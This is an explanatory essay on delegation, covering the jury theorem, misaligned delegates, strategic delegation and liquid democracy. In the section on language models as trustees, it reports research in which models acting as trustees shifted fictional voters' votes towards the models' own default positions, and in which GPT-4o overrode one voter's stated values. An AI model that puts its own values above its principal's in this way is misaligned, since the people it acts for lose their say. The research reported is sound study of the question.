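If an odd number of voters, n, are each independently right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways of picking k voters out of n. By the theorem, as the group grows, this probability rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below one half.

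Suppose three owners vote on whether the roof will last another winter, and each is independently right 60% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. An adviser who is right 80% of the time does better alone, and the owners would need 17 such voters to match her. If they care only about getting the answer right, they should let her decide.

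They would do better still with three such advisers who made their mistakes independently, since a majority of the three would be right 89.6% of the time. Concentrating votes on one good judge gains accuracy but loses the benefit of independent opinions. We need evidence from real networks of delegation to tell whether they gain more than they lose.

Independence is also harder to achieve than it looks. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) argue that voters' independence is in basic tension with their competence. Reading the surveyor's report, for example, makes every owner better informed, but if the report is wrong, it misleads them all. If the report is right 90% of the time and everyone follows it, the majority is right 90% of the time however many people vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that huge groups are infallible only under unjustified assumptions, though they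 defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of one its main metaphysical assumption. Whether the roof will last has a correct answer, but how much comfort Amara should give up to save money may not. If it doesn't, it makes no sense to say that an adviser has an 80% chance of getting it right.

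### Alignment, accuracy and reach

A principal often has to choose between an expert with somewhat different goals and no expert at all. For instance, investors use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models this choice using three properties of the delegate: *value alignment* (how closely the delegate's goals match the principal's), *accuracy* (how good the delegate's beliefs are) and *reach* (which decisions and options the delegate has access to). The principal may be uncertain about all three.

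In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 points, with equal probability. The principal, Alice, can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. Alone, she always opens it and gets 2 points on average. Her potential delegate, Bob, first learns one value that is not in the box. If Bob shared Alice's goals, he would leave the box shut whenever only −5 and 3 remained possible, which would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob's own payoff from opening is either 4 points higher or 3 points lower than hers, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens the box when he should leave it shut, or the reverse. Alice's average falls to 1.92, so she does slightly better without him.

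A smaller bias would not harm Alice here. If Bob earned an extra half point for every box he opened, he would still leave the box shut when −5 and 3 remained, because their average is −1, and his other choices would stay the same. Alice could let him handle every box of this kind, but not every kind of box, because he would open one that always contained −0.3 to earn his half point.

Misalignment does harm only when it changes a choice, and a narrow task may contain no choice that it would change. Delegating everything removes that protection. Herrmann and colleagues say that a principal *values* a delegate if, for every decision in the range under consideration, she expects the delegate's choice to be at least as good for her as any option she could pick herself. When the two have the same goals, a theorem by Kevin Dorst and colleagues (2021) makes this equivalent to *total trust*:

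E(X | the delegate expects X to be at least t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

Here E is the principal's own expectation. In words, if all she learns is that the delegate expects something to be worth at least t, she also expects it to be worth at least t.

When goals may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove a stricter result. Alice, the principal, values Bob, the delegate, only if he would prefer a to b whenever she would after learning exactly what he believed and wanted. Suppose that in some circumstance she would prefer a and he would prefer b. One can then construct a choice between two acts whose results differ only in that circumstance. Bob picks the act that is worse for Alice, and no gain elsewhere makes up for her loss. The proof works only if the range of decisions includes such choices.

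Bets on rain show how the theorem can fail to apply when the range is narrower. Alice thinks rain is 50% likely. Bob always says either 60% or 40%, but he is too cautious, because it always rains when he says 60% and never rains when he says 40%. Someone will offer Alice a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Letting Bob decide is never worse than deciding alone, and is better at any price between 40 and 60 cents. If the ticket costs 90 cents and Bob says 60%, Alice would want to buy it and Bob would refuse, but she loses nothing by delegating, since without his forecast she would have refused too. Delegating would be a mistake if the seller instead offered a 90-cent ticket that was void unless Bob said 60%, because Alice would make a sure profit whenever the ticket was valid and Bob would turn it down.

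Reach can matter even when Alice and Bob think alike. In another example, she faces one of three boxes at random and he faces one of five, including two good ones she can't reach. She averages 0.67 points and he averages 1.9, so she would gain by delegating even if he kept a point each time as a fee. Greater reach can also lead to worse problems, in which case even a delegate with perfect values may be a bad choice.

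The model treats both parties as ideal maximisers of expected utility, which Herrmann and colleagues admit is rarely true of people or AI systems. It also has only one principal and one delegate, so it leaves out the possibility that other votes make a trustee's better judgement irrelevant to the outcome.

### Language models as trustees

Fulay and colleagues tested language models in the trustee's role. They used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 fictional Americans, then had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, all since superseded) vote on 15 policies on behalf of each person. Experts disagree on ten of the policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and largely agree on the other five, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. The researchers also tested a reversed wording of every policy.

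As instructed delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote, which is closer to copying a ballot than following instructions, since nobody gave any. As trustees, they scored how good a Yes and a No would be for the person, from 0 to 100. In one version they scored each of six five-year periods, and Fulay and colleagues combined the scores as u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅, with α closer to 1 giving the future more weight. In the other they gave one short-term and one long-term score. The trustee voted for the option with the higher total.

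The weights given to the short and long term can decide the vote. For Maria, a Republican who cares for her elderly parents, Claude scored universal healthcare 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and its rejection 75 and 50. Her trustee votes Yes if the long term gets more than half the weight.

Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, with no voter described. On the contested policies, the trustees moved towards these default positions. Agreement with the default rose by between 11 and 20 percentage points, depending on the model, when the trustee gave most weight to the long term. Average support for more immigration went from 59% to 92%. The movement was very uneven across voters:

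| Voters described | Agreement with default, instructed delegate | Agreement with default, trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Where experts agree, trustees mostly moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from about 75% to nearly 100%, and Republicans' overall agreement with expert opinion rose from 68% to 87%. But the models' defaults already matched expert opinion almost everywhere, so shifting towards those defaults could have produced both results, and the experiment can't show that the trustees reasoned their way to better answers.

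Some models reasoned poorly as trustees. GPT-4o mini voted to allow genetically modified food on behalf of every voter, but when the question's wording was reversed, it voted to ban it 97% of the time. Claude Haiku did much the same. Fulay and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini was not capable enough to give stable scores.

It is also unclear how much of the shift among Republicans is bias. Some people vote against their material interests, and a trustee who judges by personal benefit should depart from those votes. Because the voters were fictional, nobody could ask them whether the trustee had understood their interests or overridden their values.

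If one model served as trustee for thousands of citizens or shareholders, its errors would not be independent, so the jury theorem would give no reason to trust the majority. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use could concentrate power in the companies that provide the models.

### Whose values the trustee applies

The main objection to trustees is that they can replace the principal's values with their own and call the result good judgement. One of the fictional voters, Margaret, is a staunch Republican in poor health who believes in self-reliance. GPT-4o voted against a government pension for everyone over 65 as her instructed delegate, but as her trustee it scored the pension 85 and 90 and rejecting it 50 and 40. It reasoned that she could use the money and did not mention her belief in self-reliance.

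Defenders of trustees can reply that the principal should supply the values and the trustee the facts. A trustee may then depart from the principal's wishes only by pointing to something that would change the principal's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pitkin recommended judging representatives by their reasons for disobeying, which is close to this view. Mansbridge's selection model has a similar safeguard, in which principal and representative question each other to check whether they still want the same things.

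This reply works well for Amara. She would accept "the roof is failing" as a reason for writing 7. The only case for writing 9 is that her dislike of spending is too strong, which is a criticism of her values. The reply also suits the policies on which experts agree, since a voter may not know the evidence on vaccines, for example.

The standard doesn't support Margaret's trustee. She already knew that she was ill and that money was tight, so the model had no new fact to offer her. It could still claim that she would change her mind with more time to think, because the standard includes time as well as knowledge. People do sometimes change their values on reflection, but a prediction that Margaret would is very hard to check, and a trustee who wants a particular result has a strong incentive to make it. If there is time before the vote, the trustee can give her the argument and let her answer.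 Otherwise, her known convictions are better evidence of what she would decide than the trustee's opinion of them.

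## The delegate as advocate: getting the person the best result

An advocate takes the principal's wishes as given and looks for the vote that will do most to fulfil them. The voter who did better under the Borda count by submitting a false ranking would have wanted a delegate of this kind. In symbols, let f be the rule that turns votes into an outcome, uᵢ the principal's payoff and r₋ᵢ everyone else's votes. The advocate casts a vote rᵢ such that

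uᵢ(f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(f(r′, r₋ᵢ)), for every other vote r′ that the rules allow.

One way to get such a vote is to tell a clever delegate what you want and leave the tactics to them. Another is *strategic delegation*, which means appointing someone whose preferences differ from yours because you expect a better result. That delegate can simply vote sincerely.

### Why a moderate town sends an extremist

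Suppose two towns share a bus service and must set its funding on a scale from 0 to 10. Ashby wants 2 and Marston wants 6. Each town sends a delegate, who names the figure they personally favour, and the funding is the average of the two. If each town sends a delegate who agrees with it, the funding is 4.

Marston can do better. If it sends an enthusiast who wants 10, the average rises to 6, exactly what Marston wants. Ashby's best reply is to send someone who would abolish the service:

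| | Marston sends 6 | Marston sends 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby sends 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ashby sends 0 | 3 | 5 |

With delegates at 0 and 10 the funding is 5, and neither town can improve on that by changing its delegate. Ashby would prefer a delegate below 0 and Marston one above 10, but the scale runs only from 0 to 10. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which each party's choice is the best reply to the others'. Compared with honest voting on both sides, Marston ends up one point from its ideal instead of two, and Ashby three points instead of two. But Ashby would do even worse if it went back to a like-minded delegate, because the funding would rise to 6.

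*Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) gives a formula for the outcome of such contests. With n equally weighted voters on this scale, the equilibrium outcome is the median of their n ideal points and n − 1 fixed points spaced evenly between 0 and 10. For two towns the only fixed point is 5, so the outcome here is 5, the median of 2, 5 and 6. If the towns had wanted 6 and 8, the outcome would have been 6, the median of 5, 6 and 8. The more moderate town would have gotten exactly what it wanted because it would have had more room to exaggerate.

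In a large group, nearly everyone who wants more than the outcome votes 10 and nearly everyone who wants less votes 0. The damage is limited, though. If the average ideal is 5, the equilibrium lies between about 2.9 and 7.1. Renault and Trannoy see similar behaviour in France, where firms pay a training tax and choose which schools receive it. The total is in effect an average of the firms' choices, and firms typically give their whole share to one institution. People may exaggerate less in a laboratory. In an experiment by Marchese and Montefiori (2010), cited by Renault and Trannoy, the results fell between the average expected from honest voting and the one predicted for strategic voting.

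Exaggeration no longer helps if the towns take the median instead, just as Dora gained nothing by writing 10 on her slip. Suppose a third town, Colby, joins the service and wants 9. If each town sends a delegate who agrees with it, the median is 6. It is still 6 if Ashby sends its abolitionist or Colby sends someone who wants 10. So under the median rule, a town can do no better than send a delegate who agrees with it.

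### Choosing a delegate as choosing a report

When delegates vote sincerely, appointing one has the same effect as submitting that delegate's ranking. A town that gains by sending a delegate whose preferences differ from its own is therefore like a voter who gains by filling in a false ballot. A strategyproof rule removes any reason to do either.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore applies to the choice of delegates. If principals can find delegates with any ranking they like, then under every non-dictatorial rule within the theorem's scope, some principal in some situation does better with a delegate who disagrees with them than with a like-minded one.

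Tactical voting by delegates doesn't remove the difficulty. If it leads to one definite winner for each combination of their true preferences, the whole process is itself a rule for choosing a winner from those preferences, and the theorem applies to it as long as it meets the same conditions.

The theorem proves only that such situations exist. Ashby and Marston knew each other's wishes, but a principal who knows little about the other delegates may have no better option than a delegate who shares the principal's views, and may not find a suitable extremist willing to serve. The three towns that took the median avoided the problem because their preferences were single-peaked.

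### Firms that hire aggressive managers

Economists studied strategic delegation in business before they applied it to legislatures. Thomas Schelling remarked in 1960 that extortionists employ sadists because a threat is more credible from someone who might enjoy carrying it out. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, applied this idea to a monopolist facing a possible competitor. Once the competitor enters the market, a price war would cost the monopolist more than sharing the customers would. The competitor knows this, so it enters. But if the owners have appointed a manager who would fight regardless, the competitor stays out, and the firm earns more than it would under a manager who cared only about profit.

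A bonus for sales can also make a manager aggressive. In the classic models of the 1980s, as Fanti, Gori and Sodini explain in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, two firms sell competing products and choose how much to produce. Each owner gains by rewarding the manager for sales as well as profit, because the rival cuts production in response. When both owners do it, the firms produce so much that both owners earn less than if neither had. If the firms set prices instead, the owners prefer to penalise sales. Both managers then charge more, and both owners gain at their customers' expense.

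An aggressive manager deters a competitor only if the competitor knows about the appointment and does not expect the owners to overrule the manager. Such an advocate therefore needs some independence from the principal, which a strictly instructed delegate lacks.

### Voting rules and the people they attract

*Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods* (Besley and Coate, 1999) applies the idea to elected representatives. In the model, two districts each elect one representative to a common legislature, which decides how much to spend on roads or parks in each district and funds all of it with a tax the districts share equally. Each district enjoys its own roads but pays only half their cost.

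Suppose the representatives cooperate and choose the spending that maximises their combined satisfaction. The voters in each district then have a reason to elect someone keener on public spending than they are. If the two districts are identical, neither benefits from the other's roads, and the median voter would ideally spend a fifth of income on public goods, spending in the model comes to a third. Everyone pays for more than they wanted because each district was trying to get the other to pay for its roads. *Local agency costs of political centralization* (2021) describes the effect as people misrepresenting their demand for local public goods, although the voters never state a false preference and only elect people who want more spending than they do.

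In another version of the model, one representative, chosen at random, decides for both districts. This removes the incentive to elect a spendthrift, because a district's representative matters only when making the decision alone, and in that case the voters want someone exactly like themselves.

When both districts benefit equally from all spending and the legislature cooperates, it spends the average of what the two representatives want. The district that wants less spending elects someone who sees no value in public goods, while the other elects someone who values them twice as much as its median voter does. This is like the case of Ashby and Marston, except that the district that wants more spending gets exactly the amount it wants.

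Harstad (2008), in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*, asks whether districts should appoint enthusiasts or sceptics, a point on which earlier work disagreed. In this model, many districts send delegates to decide on a joint project and on payments between districts. A majority coalition forms, and its members bargain over the terms. Two considerations pull the districts in opposite directions:

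- *Bargaining power*: a sceptic inside the coalition gets better terms, because the others must offer more to win the sceptic's consent. For every euro by which the delegate undervalues the project, the district pays one euro less.
- *Political power*: an enthusiast is more likely to get into the coalition, because enthusiasts are cheap to satisfy. Districts outside it pay the maximum tax and receive nothing.

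Which consideration matters more depends on the size of the majority needed. When a small majority is enough, many districts can end up outside the coalition, and its few members share what the outsiders pay. A district gains a great deal by getting in, so it appoints an enthusiast. Districts appoint sceptics when the rule is close to unanimity, because nearly everyone gets in anyway and there are few outsiders to exploit.

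If delegates shared their principals' preferences, unanimity would be the best rule in Harstad's model, because a smaller majority approves projects without counting the minority's losses. But unanimity also leads principals to appoint sceptical delegates, who turn down projects that their own principals would have wanted. The best rule is therefore usually somewhat short of unanimity. Under that rule, the average delegate still likes the project less than the average principal does, which offsets the majority's disregard for the minority's losses.

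Harstad suggests that the model fits the European Union. The Council of Ministers, which typically needs unanimity or a large majority, has a reputation for resisting change, while the Parliament, which decides by simple majority, does not. This single comparison is weak evidence, since ministers and members of parliament differ in many other ways. A biased delegate can also cause problems at home. A government that appoints a hard-line agriculture minister for negotiations abroad has to live with that minister's decisions on domestic farming, and Harstad shows that this drawback limits strategic appointments.

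### Telling the delegate the truth

Instead of hiring an abolitionist, Ashby could tell a loyal and capable delegate that it wants 2 and let the delegate work out that the best figure to name is 0. Marston could do the same, and the funding would again be 5.

This arrangement resembles the one in a standard argument from the theory of incentives, the *revelation principle*. Suppose each member of a group has a plan for what to do under every set of wishes they might have, and each plan is the best reply, on average, to the others' plans. Each member now reports their wishes to a machine, which carries out the matching part of their plan. Lying to the machine would only make it carry out the part meant for different wishes. The member could have acted that way without the machine and had no reason to, so they have no reason to lie to it either. People could therefore reach any result of acting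 strategically by telling the truth to a machine that acts strategically for them.

The principle doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because it guarantees less than strategyproofness. It makes honesty a member's best policy if the other members are honest and their machines follow the plans, whereas a strategyproof rule makes honesty best whatever anyone else does. The two towns happen to have the stronger guarantee. Renault and Trannoy point out that the formula for the towns' equilibrium, the median of their two ideal points and 5, belongs to the family of rules that Moulin proved strategyproof. The towns could even apply the formula directly, without delegates.

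The argument also assumes that the other machines behave the same whatever you tell yours, which isn't true of many software agents. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies agents that repeatedly play a game against one another and learn from the results, as automated bidders do in online advertising. Each agent tries to do as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight. Because the agents adapt to one another, what you tell yours eventually affects how the others behave.

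Their simplest example has two firms that make the same product at a cost of 1/2 per unit. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity produced. If both firms give their agents the true cost, each agent learns to produce 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm instead tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, that agent produces more than it would with the true cost, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the firm that lied earns 1/32. When each firm chooses its most profitable lie given the other's lie, both report a cost of 2/5 and earn 1/50 each, less than if both had been honest.

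Understating the cost by 1/10 has exactly the same effect on an agent as paying a manager a bonus of 1/10 for each unit sold. So the old result about aggressive managers still applies, except that the owner now has to deceive the delegate instead of rewarding it.

The loss is not inevitable. Kolumbus and Nisan also describe a game in which both users gain when both misreport, and a class of games in which both users, in equilibrium, get the same result from misreporting as they would from honesty. They also found that learning agents can reverse the incentive to be truthful in an auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so people who bid for themselves can do no better than bid what the item is worth to them. People who bid through learning agents can gain by misstating that value. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid,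 so people who bid for themselves can gain by bidding less than the item is worth to them, while those who use learning agents prefer to tell their agents the truth.

### When explaining yourself takes effort

The revelation principle treats telling the truth as free, but nobody has time to explain all their preferences to an AI system. Chen and colleagues built their game around this cost. Each of two members decides how much to reveal to an AI delegate, from nothing (α = 0) to everything (α = 1). The delegate fills the gaps with its *prior*, μ, which is what it would assume about anybody. If the member's true preference is θ, the delegate's estimate is, on average,

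λ(α)θ + [1 − λ(α)]μ

Here λ(α) is the weight the delegate gives to the person rather than the prior, and it rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The group's decision is the average of the two estimates. Each member's total loss is the squared distance between the decision and θ, plus a penalty for revealing α. That penalty grows without limit as α approaches 1, so nobody reveals everything.

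Members reveal more when their preferences lie on opposite sides of the prior than when they lie on the same side. Suppose the prior is 5, λ(α) = α, and the cost function is the one from the paper's simulations, −ln(1 − α). If one member wants 8 and the other wants 2, each reveals about 89%, because each has to offset the other's influence. The decision is 5, the same as if they had met in person.

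If both members want 8, each relies partly on the other to do the explaining and reveals only about 67%. The decision is 7, which neither of them wants, even though they agree and each has a delegate.

Chen and colleagues compare these results with direct participation, in which both members state their preferences exactly but each bears a fixed loss from the time and effort involved. Leaving out effort, the members' combined preference loss is never lower with AI delegates, because direct participation always selects the average of the two preferences, which is the point with the smallest total squared distance from them. When effort is included, members can be better off with delegates. The two members who both want 8 each lose 1 from the decision and about 1.1 from explaining themselves, so delegates leave them better off only if the loss from attending would be more than about 2.1 each.

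One member can gain even on preferences alone. If one wants 8 and the other wants 5, which is also the prior, direct participation gives 6.5. With AI delegates, the second member reveals nothing, the first reveals about 81%, and the decision is about 6.2. People whose tastes match the model's assumptions get a small advantage without doing anything, at the expense of people with unusual tastes.

The game has only two members and one dimension of preference, and members can withhold information but not lie. The ban on lying matters a lot because the decision is an average. If Ashby and Marston could tell their AI delegates anything without penalty, and the delegates passed on what they heard, each town would exaggerate exactly as it did when choosing a human delegate.

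### A market run by AI advocates

In these models every delegate is equally capable. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when some delegates bargain better than others. In December 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, set up a week-long market for second-hand goods among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each employee then got an AI agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled in ordinary prose and closed deals without consulting anyone.

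Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead of Opus. People exchanged the goods afterwards in only one of the markets, an all-Opus one, and they didn't know which it was until they had completed a survey. In that market the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The agents could misjudge what people needed, and one bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned.

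The stronger model got people better results. In the mixed markets, a participant made about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was only $12, so these differences are substantial. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates come from completed deals, so they may overstate the advantage if Opus was also better at spotting good opportunities.

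Instructions seemed to matter less than the model. Participants who asked their agents to bargain hard sold their goods for about $6 more, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic controlled for those prices, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who asked their agents to bargain hard did not pay less either. But participants chose their own instructions, so this comparison was not randomised, as the comparison of models was.

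The people with weaker advocates showed little sign of noticing. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus market's results higher and 11 the Haiku market's, without knowing which was which. That split could easily be chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference for the better agent.

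Anthropic calls the project a pilot with a self-selected group of participants. They worked for the company that makes the models and were trading with colleagues, which led one of them to ask his agent to be nice. The company had also given each of them the $100. The experiment is good evidence that a more capable model can get its principal a better price, but it can't show how large the advantage would be among strangers, or in a market where businesses design their agents to exploit everyone else's.

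## The delegate as appointee: votes that can be passed on and taken back

On the appointee account, a delegate acts for a person if that person gave the delegate their vote and can take it back, however well or badly the delegate uses it. The agents in Anthropic's market bargained with unequal skill, but on this account they were all delegates, because each traded for an employee who had volunteered.

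This rules out even a perfect stand-in that nobody appointed, such as the impostor who wrote 7 in Amara's place. It also rules out a model that always predicts Emil's vote correctly and submits his ballot without asking him. Even if the model could also predict that Emil would agree to this, it would still need his permission, just as a neighbour who correctly predicts that Emil would lend him his car still has to ask before taking it.

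Appointment also binds Emil to votes he dislikes. If he appoints Dora and she votes against repainting the stairwell, her vote counts as his even though he wanted the work done. Pitkin called theories of this kind "formalistic" and objected that they explain how representatives gain and lose their position but offer no standard for judging what they do in it. Recall partly answers her objection, because Emil can judge Dora by any standard he likes and take back his vote if she falls short, provided he notices in time what she is doing.

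In *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting*, the economist James Green-Armytage (2014) takes two democratic rights as axioms: citizens may vote on collective decisions, and they may delegate their votes and revoke the delegation as they see fit. The right to delegate protects people who lack the time to vote or to study the question. He adds that delegation passes information from the delegate to the voter, so banning it would restrict that flow. This last argument is weaker, since people could still ask a friend how to vote.

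### From company meetings to liquid democracy

Several reformers have proposed that legislatures use proxies, much as companies do at shareholders' meetings. *The Origins of Liquid Democracy*, by the software developer Jan Behrens (2017), begins its history in 1884 with Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll. Dodgson wanted parliamentary candidates to be able to transfer votes to one another so that none were wasted. He said that a voter gives the candidate a vote "as his absolute property", which meant the voter could not take it back.

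In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed that each representative cast as many votes in the legislature as they had supporters. Citizens could also represent themselves, following the debates by broadcast and voting "by wire". Tullock's scheme did not provide a way to withdraw a vote immediately.

Miller (1969), in *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process*, expected every home to have a computer console within a few decades. Citizens would use it to vote on bills themselves or to appoint a proxy, as shareholders do, for as long as they liked. They could dismiss the proxy from one hour to the next.

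Miller thought this would make representatives freer to follow their consciences. A representative who changed position would lose some proxies but could replace them with others from people anywhere who held the new position. Burke, for example, could have replaced the support he lost in Bristol without needing a patron's safe seat. But recall could equally have the opposite effect, since representatives who can lose their power within the hour have a strong reason to follow public opinion. Martin Shubik, another economist, worried about the speed and, as Green-Armytage recounts, suggested in 1970 that the public should vote on every referendum twice, at least six weeks apart.

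Later proposals added the remaining features. In 1995 Rob Lanphier suggested letting people choose different "stewards" for different subjects and overrule them on particular votes. Around 2002 Bryan Ford proposed letting delegates pass on the votes they received, and Behrens thinks Ford may have been the first to propose this. Proxy voting with this feature is now called *liquid democracy*. In 2009 Behrens and three colleagues presented LiquidFeedback, a program for running it, and Germany's Pirate Party made the idea widely known.

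Passing votes on raises a problem for the appointee account. If Amara appoints Bruno and Bruno passes her vote to Chen, it isn't obvious that she has appointed Chen. Dodgson argued that anyone who trusts a man enough to send him to parliament can trust him to transfer a vote. But Amara may trust Bruno's opinions about roofs without trusting his choice of who should cast her vote. She also can't dismiss Chen without dismissing Bruno.

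The designers of liquid democracy also describe the arrangement as copying. Amara's ballot copies Bruno's, and Bruno's copies Chen's, so nobody hands over anything. Green-Armytage prefers this description to one in which the proxy receives a "blank check". If this description is right, it should make no difference whether Amara copies a vote through the system or by hand, but this is surprisingly hard to arrange.

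### Chains, cycles and lost votes

A *delegation graph* has a point for every voter and an arrow from each voter to every delegate they name. Casting voters, who vote directly, have no outgoing arrows. If everyone names at most one delegate, a vote follows the arrows until it reaches a casting voter. That voter's weight is 1 plus the number of other people whose votes reach them.

Some chains of delegation never reach a person who votes. If Amara names Bruno, Bruno names Chen and Chen names Amara, the delegations form a cycle, and nobody casts their three votes or any that other people have passed to them. The developers of LiquidFeedback consider this harmless because the cycle ends as soon as one of the three votes. If Amara votes, her own delegation lapses and she casts all three votes.

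Christoff and Grossi (2017), in *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy*, point out that if none of the three votes, everyone in the cycle goes unrepresented. They also calculate how often a whole electorate could lose its votes in this way. Suppose that each of n people is equally likely to vote Yes, vote No or name any particular one of the others. The probability that nobody votes is then

((n − 1)/(n + 1))ⁿ

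which approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%, as n grows. Christoff and Grossi warn against taking this as a realistic estimate. With so many possible delegates to choose from, only about two people in the whole electorate would vote for themselves on average.

One proposal is to ask everyone for a vote as well as a delegate. When votes get caught in a cycle, they would be cast according to the majority view of the people in the cycle. The votes would then still count, but this means asking people for an opinion on a question they may have delegated because they had none.

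### Backup delegates

Another remedy is to let people rank several delegates, so that a vote can go to a lower choice when a higher one does not lead to a casting voter. *Anonymous and Copy-Robust Delegations for Liquid Democracy* (Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2024) cites simulations in which one or two backup delegates per person gave almost everyone a route to a casting voter.

Backups often create several possible routes for the same vote, so the group needs a delegation rule to choose among them. Brill, Delemazure and colleagues (2021), in *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations*, describe each route by the ranks of the choices along it. For instance, a route written (1, 2) goes to the voter's first choice and then to that person's second choice. Two simple rules are:

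- *Depth-first*: prefer the route that starts with the highest-ranked delegate. If two routes start in the same way, compare the next step, and so on.
- *Breadth-first*: prefer the route with the fewest steps. If two routes are equally short, compare them as the depth-first rule does.

Suppose the five owners are voting on solar panels, and Chen, Dora and Emil cast their own votes. Amara and Bruno rank each other first as delegates, and Amara's second choice is Chen while Bruno's is Dora. Under the depth-first rule, Amara's vote goes to Bruno and then to Dora, while Bruno's goes to Amara and then to Chen. Under the breadth-first rule, Amara's vote goes straight to Chen and Bruno's straight to Dora.

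Each rule can produce odd results. The depth-first rule would send a vote to your first choice's hundredth choice rather than to your own second choice. The breadth-first rule would use that same route rather than one that is a step longer but uses only first and second choices.

Brill and colleagues compared the rules on simulated networks of 1,000 voters. Breadth-first routes averaged 1.4 steps, but in each network the rule typically passed at least one voter's vote to their tenth choice. Depth-first rarely used a choice below third, but its routes averaged 5 steps, and the longest in each network averaged about 23. A compromise called MinSum, which picks the route with the lowest sum of ranks, averaged 1.9 steps and seldom used a choice below fifth. People who doubt that trust extends through a long chain of strangers will prefer breadth-first or MinSum.

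### Four requirements for a delegation rule

Researchers also judge delegation rules by general requirements, or axioms. Let A(v, s) be the share of v's vote that goes to casting voter s. If a rule never splits votes, each share is 0 or 1. The weight of s is π(s) = 1 + Σ A(v, s), where the sum is over all voters v who delegate. The *representatives* of v are the casting voters who receive some of v's vote. A′ and π′ are the shares and weights after a change.

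- *Confluence*: once a vote reaches someone who delegates, it goes wherever that person's own vote goes. For unsplit votes, if v's route passes through u, then A(v, s) = A(u, s) for every s.
- *Anonymity*: only the pattern of choices matters, not the names. If σ is any renaming of the voters and A′ is the result after it, then A′(σ(v), σ(s)) = A(v, s).
- *Copy-robustness*: if v votes instead of delegating, the combined weight of v and v's former representatives stays the same. In symbols, π′(v) + Σ π′(s) = Σ π(s), where both sums cover v's former representatives.
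- *Guru participation*: if v drops out altogether, nobody except v's representatives loses weight. That is, π′(s) ≥ π(s) for every other casting voter s. ("Guru" is a nickname for the casting voter at the end of a chain.)

The case for confluence is that it makes delegates easier to hold to account. Tyrovolas, Constantinescu and Elkind (2023), in *Unravelling Expressive Delegations*, note that under a confluent rule people can see which delegate received their vote. The depth-first rule is not confluent. In the solar panel vote, it sends Amara's vote through Bruno to Dora, while Bruno's own vote ends up with Chen, so Bruno can't give Amara a single answer about where the votes that reach him go.

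Guru participation requires that nobody be worse off for receiving someone else's vote. The depth-first rule fails this requirement too. Chen holds Bruno's vote and Dora holds Amara's, so each has a weight of 2. If Bruno dropped out, Amara's vote would go to Chen, leaving Chen with 2 and Dora with 1. If Chen and Dora disagree about solar panels, Chen would be better off without Bruno's vote.

Copy-robustness comes from the developers of LiquidFeedback. Behrens and Swierczek (2015) argue in *Preferential Delegation and the Problem of Negative Voting Weight* that if a system treats copying a delegate's vote by hand differently from delegating, it gives some people an advantage that depends on their social connections or technical skill. Someone who understood the rule could ask a delegate how to vote, cast the same vote personally instead of delegating, and so bring in extra votes for their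 side.

### Why three of the requirements conflict

Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin proved that no rule can satisfy confluence, anonymity and copy-robustness together if it sends each vote whole to a single casting voter. The example of the vote on solar panels contains most of the proof.

Amara's vote can go to Chen or Dora, and so can Bruno's, which gives four possible results. Sending both votes to Chen, or both to Dora, violates anonymity. The pattern of choices stays the same if Amara swaps names with Bruno and Chen with Dora, so the rule can't favour Chen or Dora. Sending Amara's vote to Dora and Bruno's to Chen violates confluence, as the depth-first rule did. The only result left sends Amara's vote to Chen and Bruno's to Dora.

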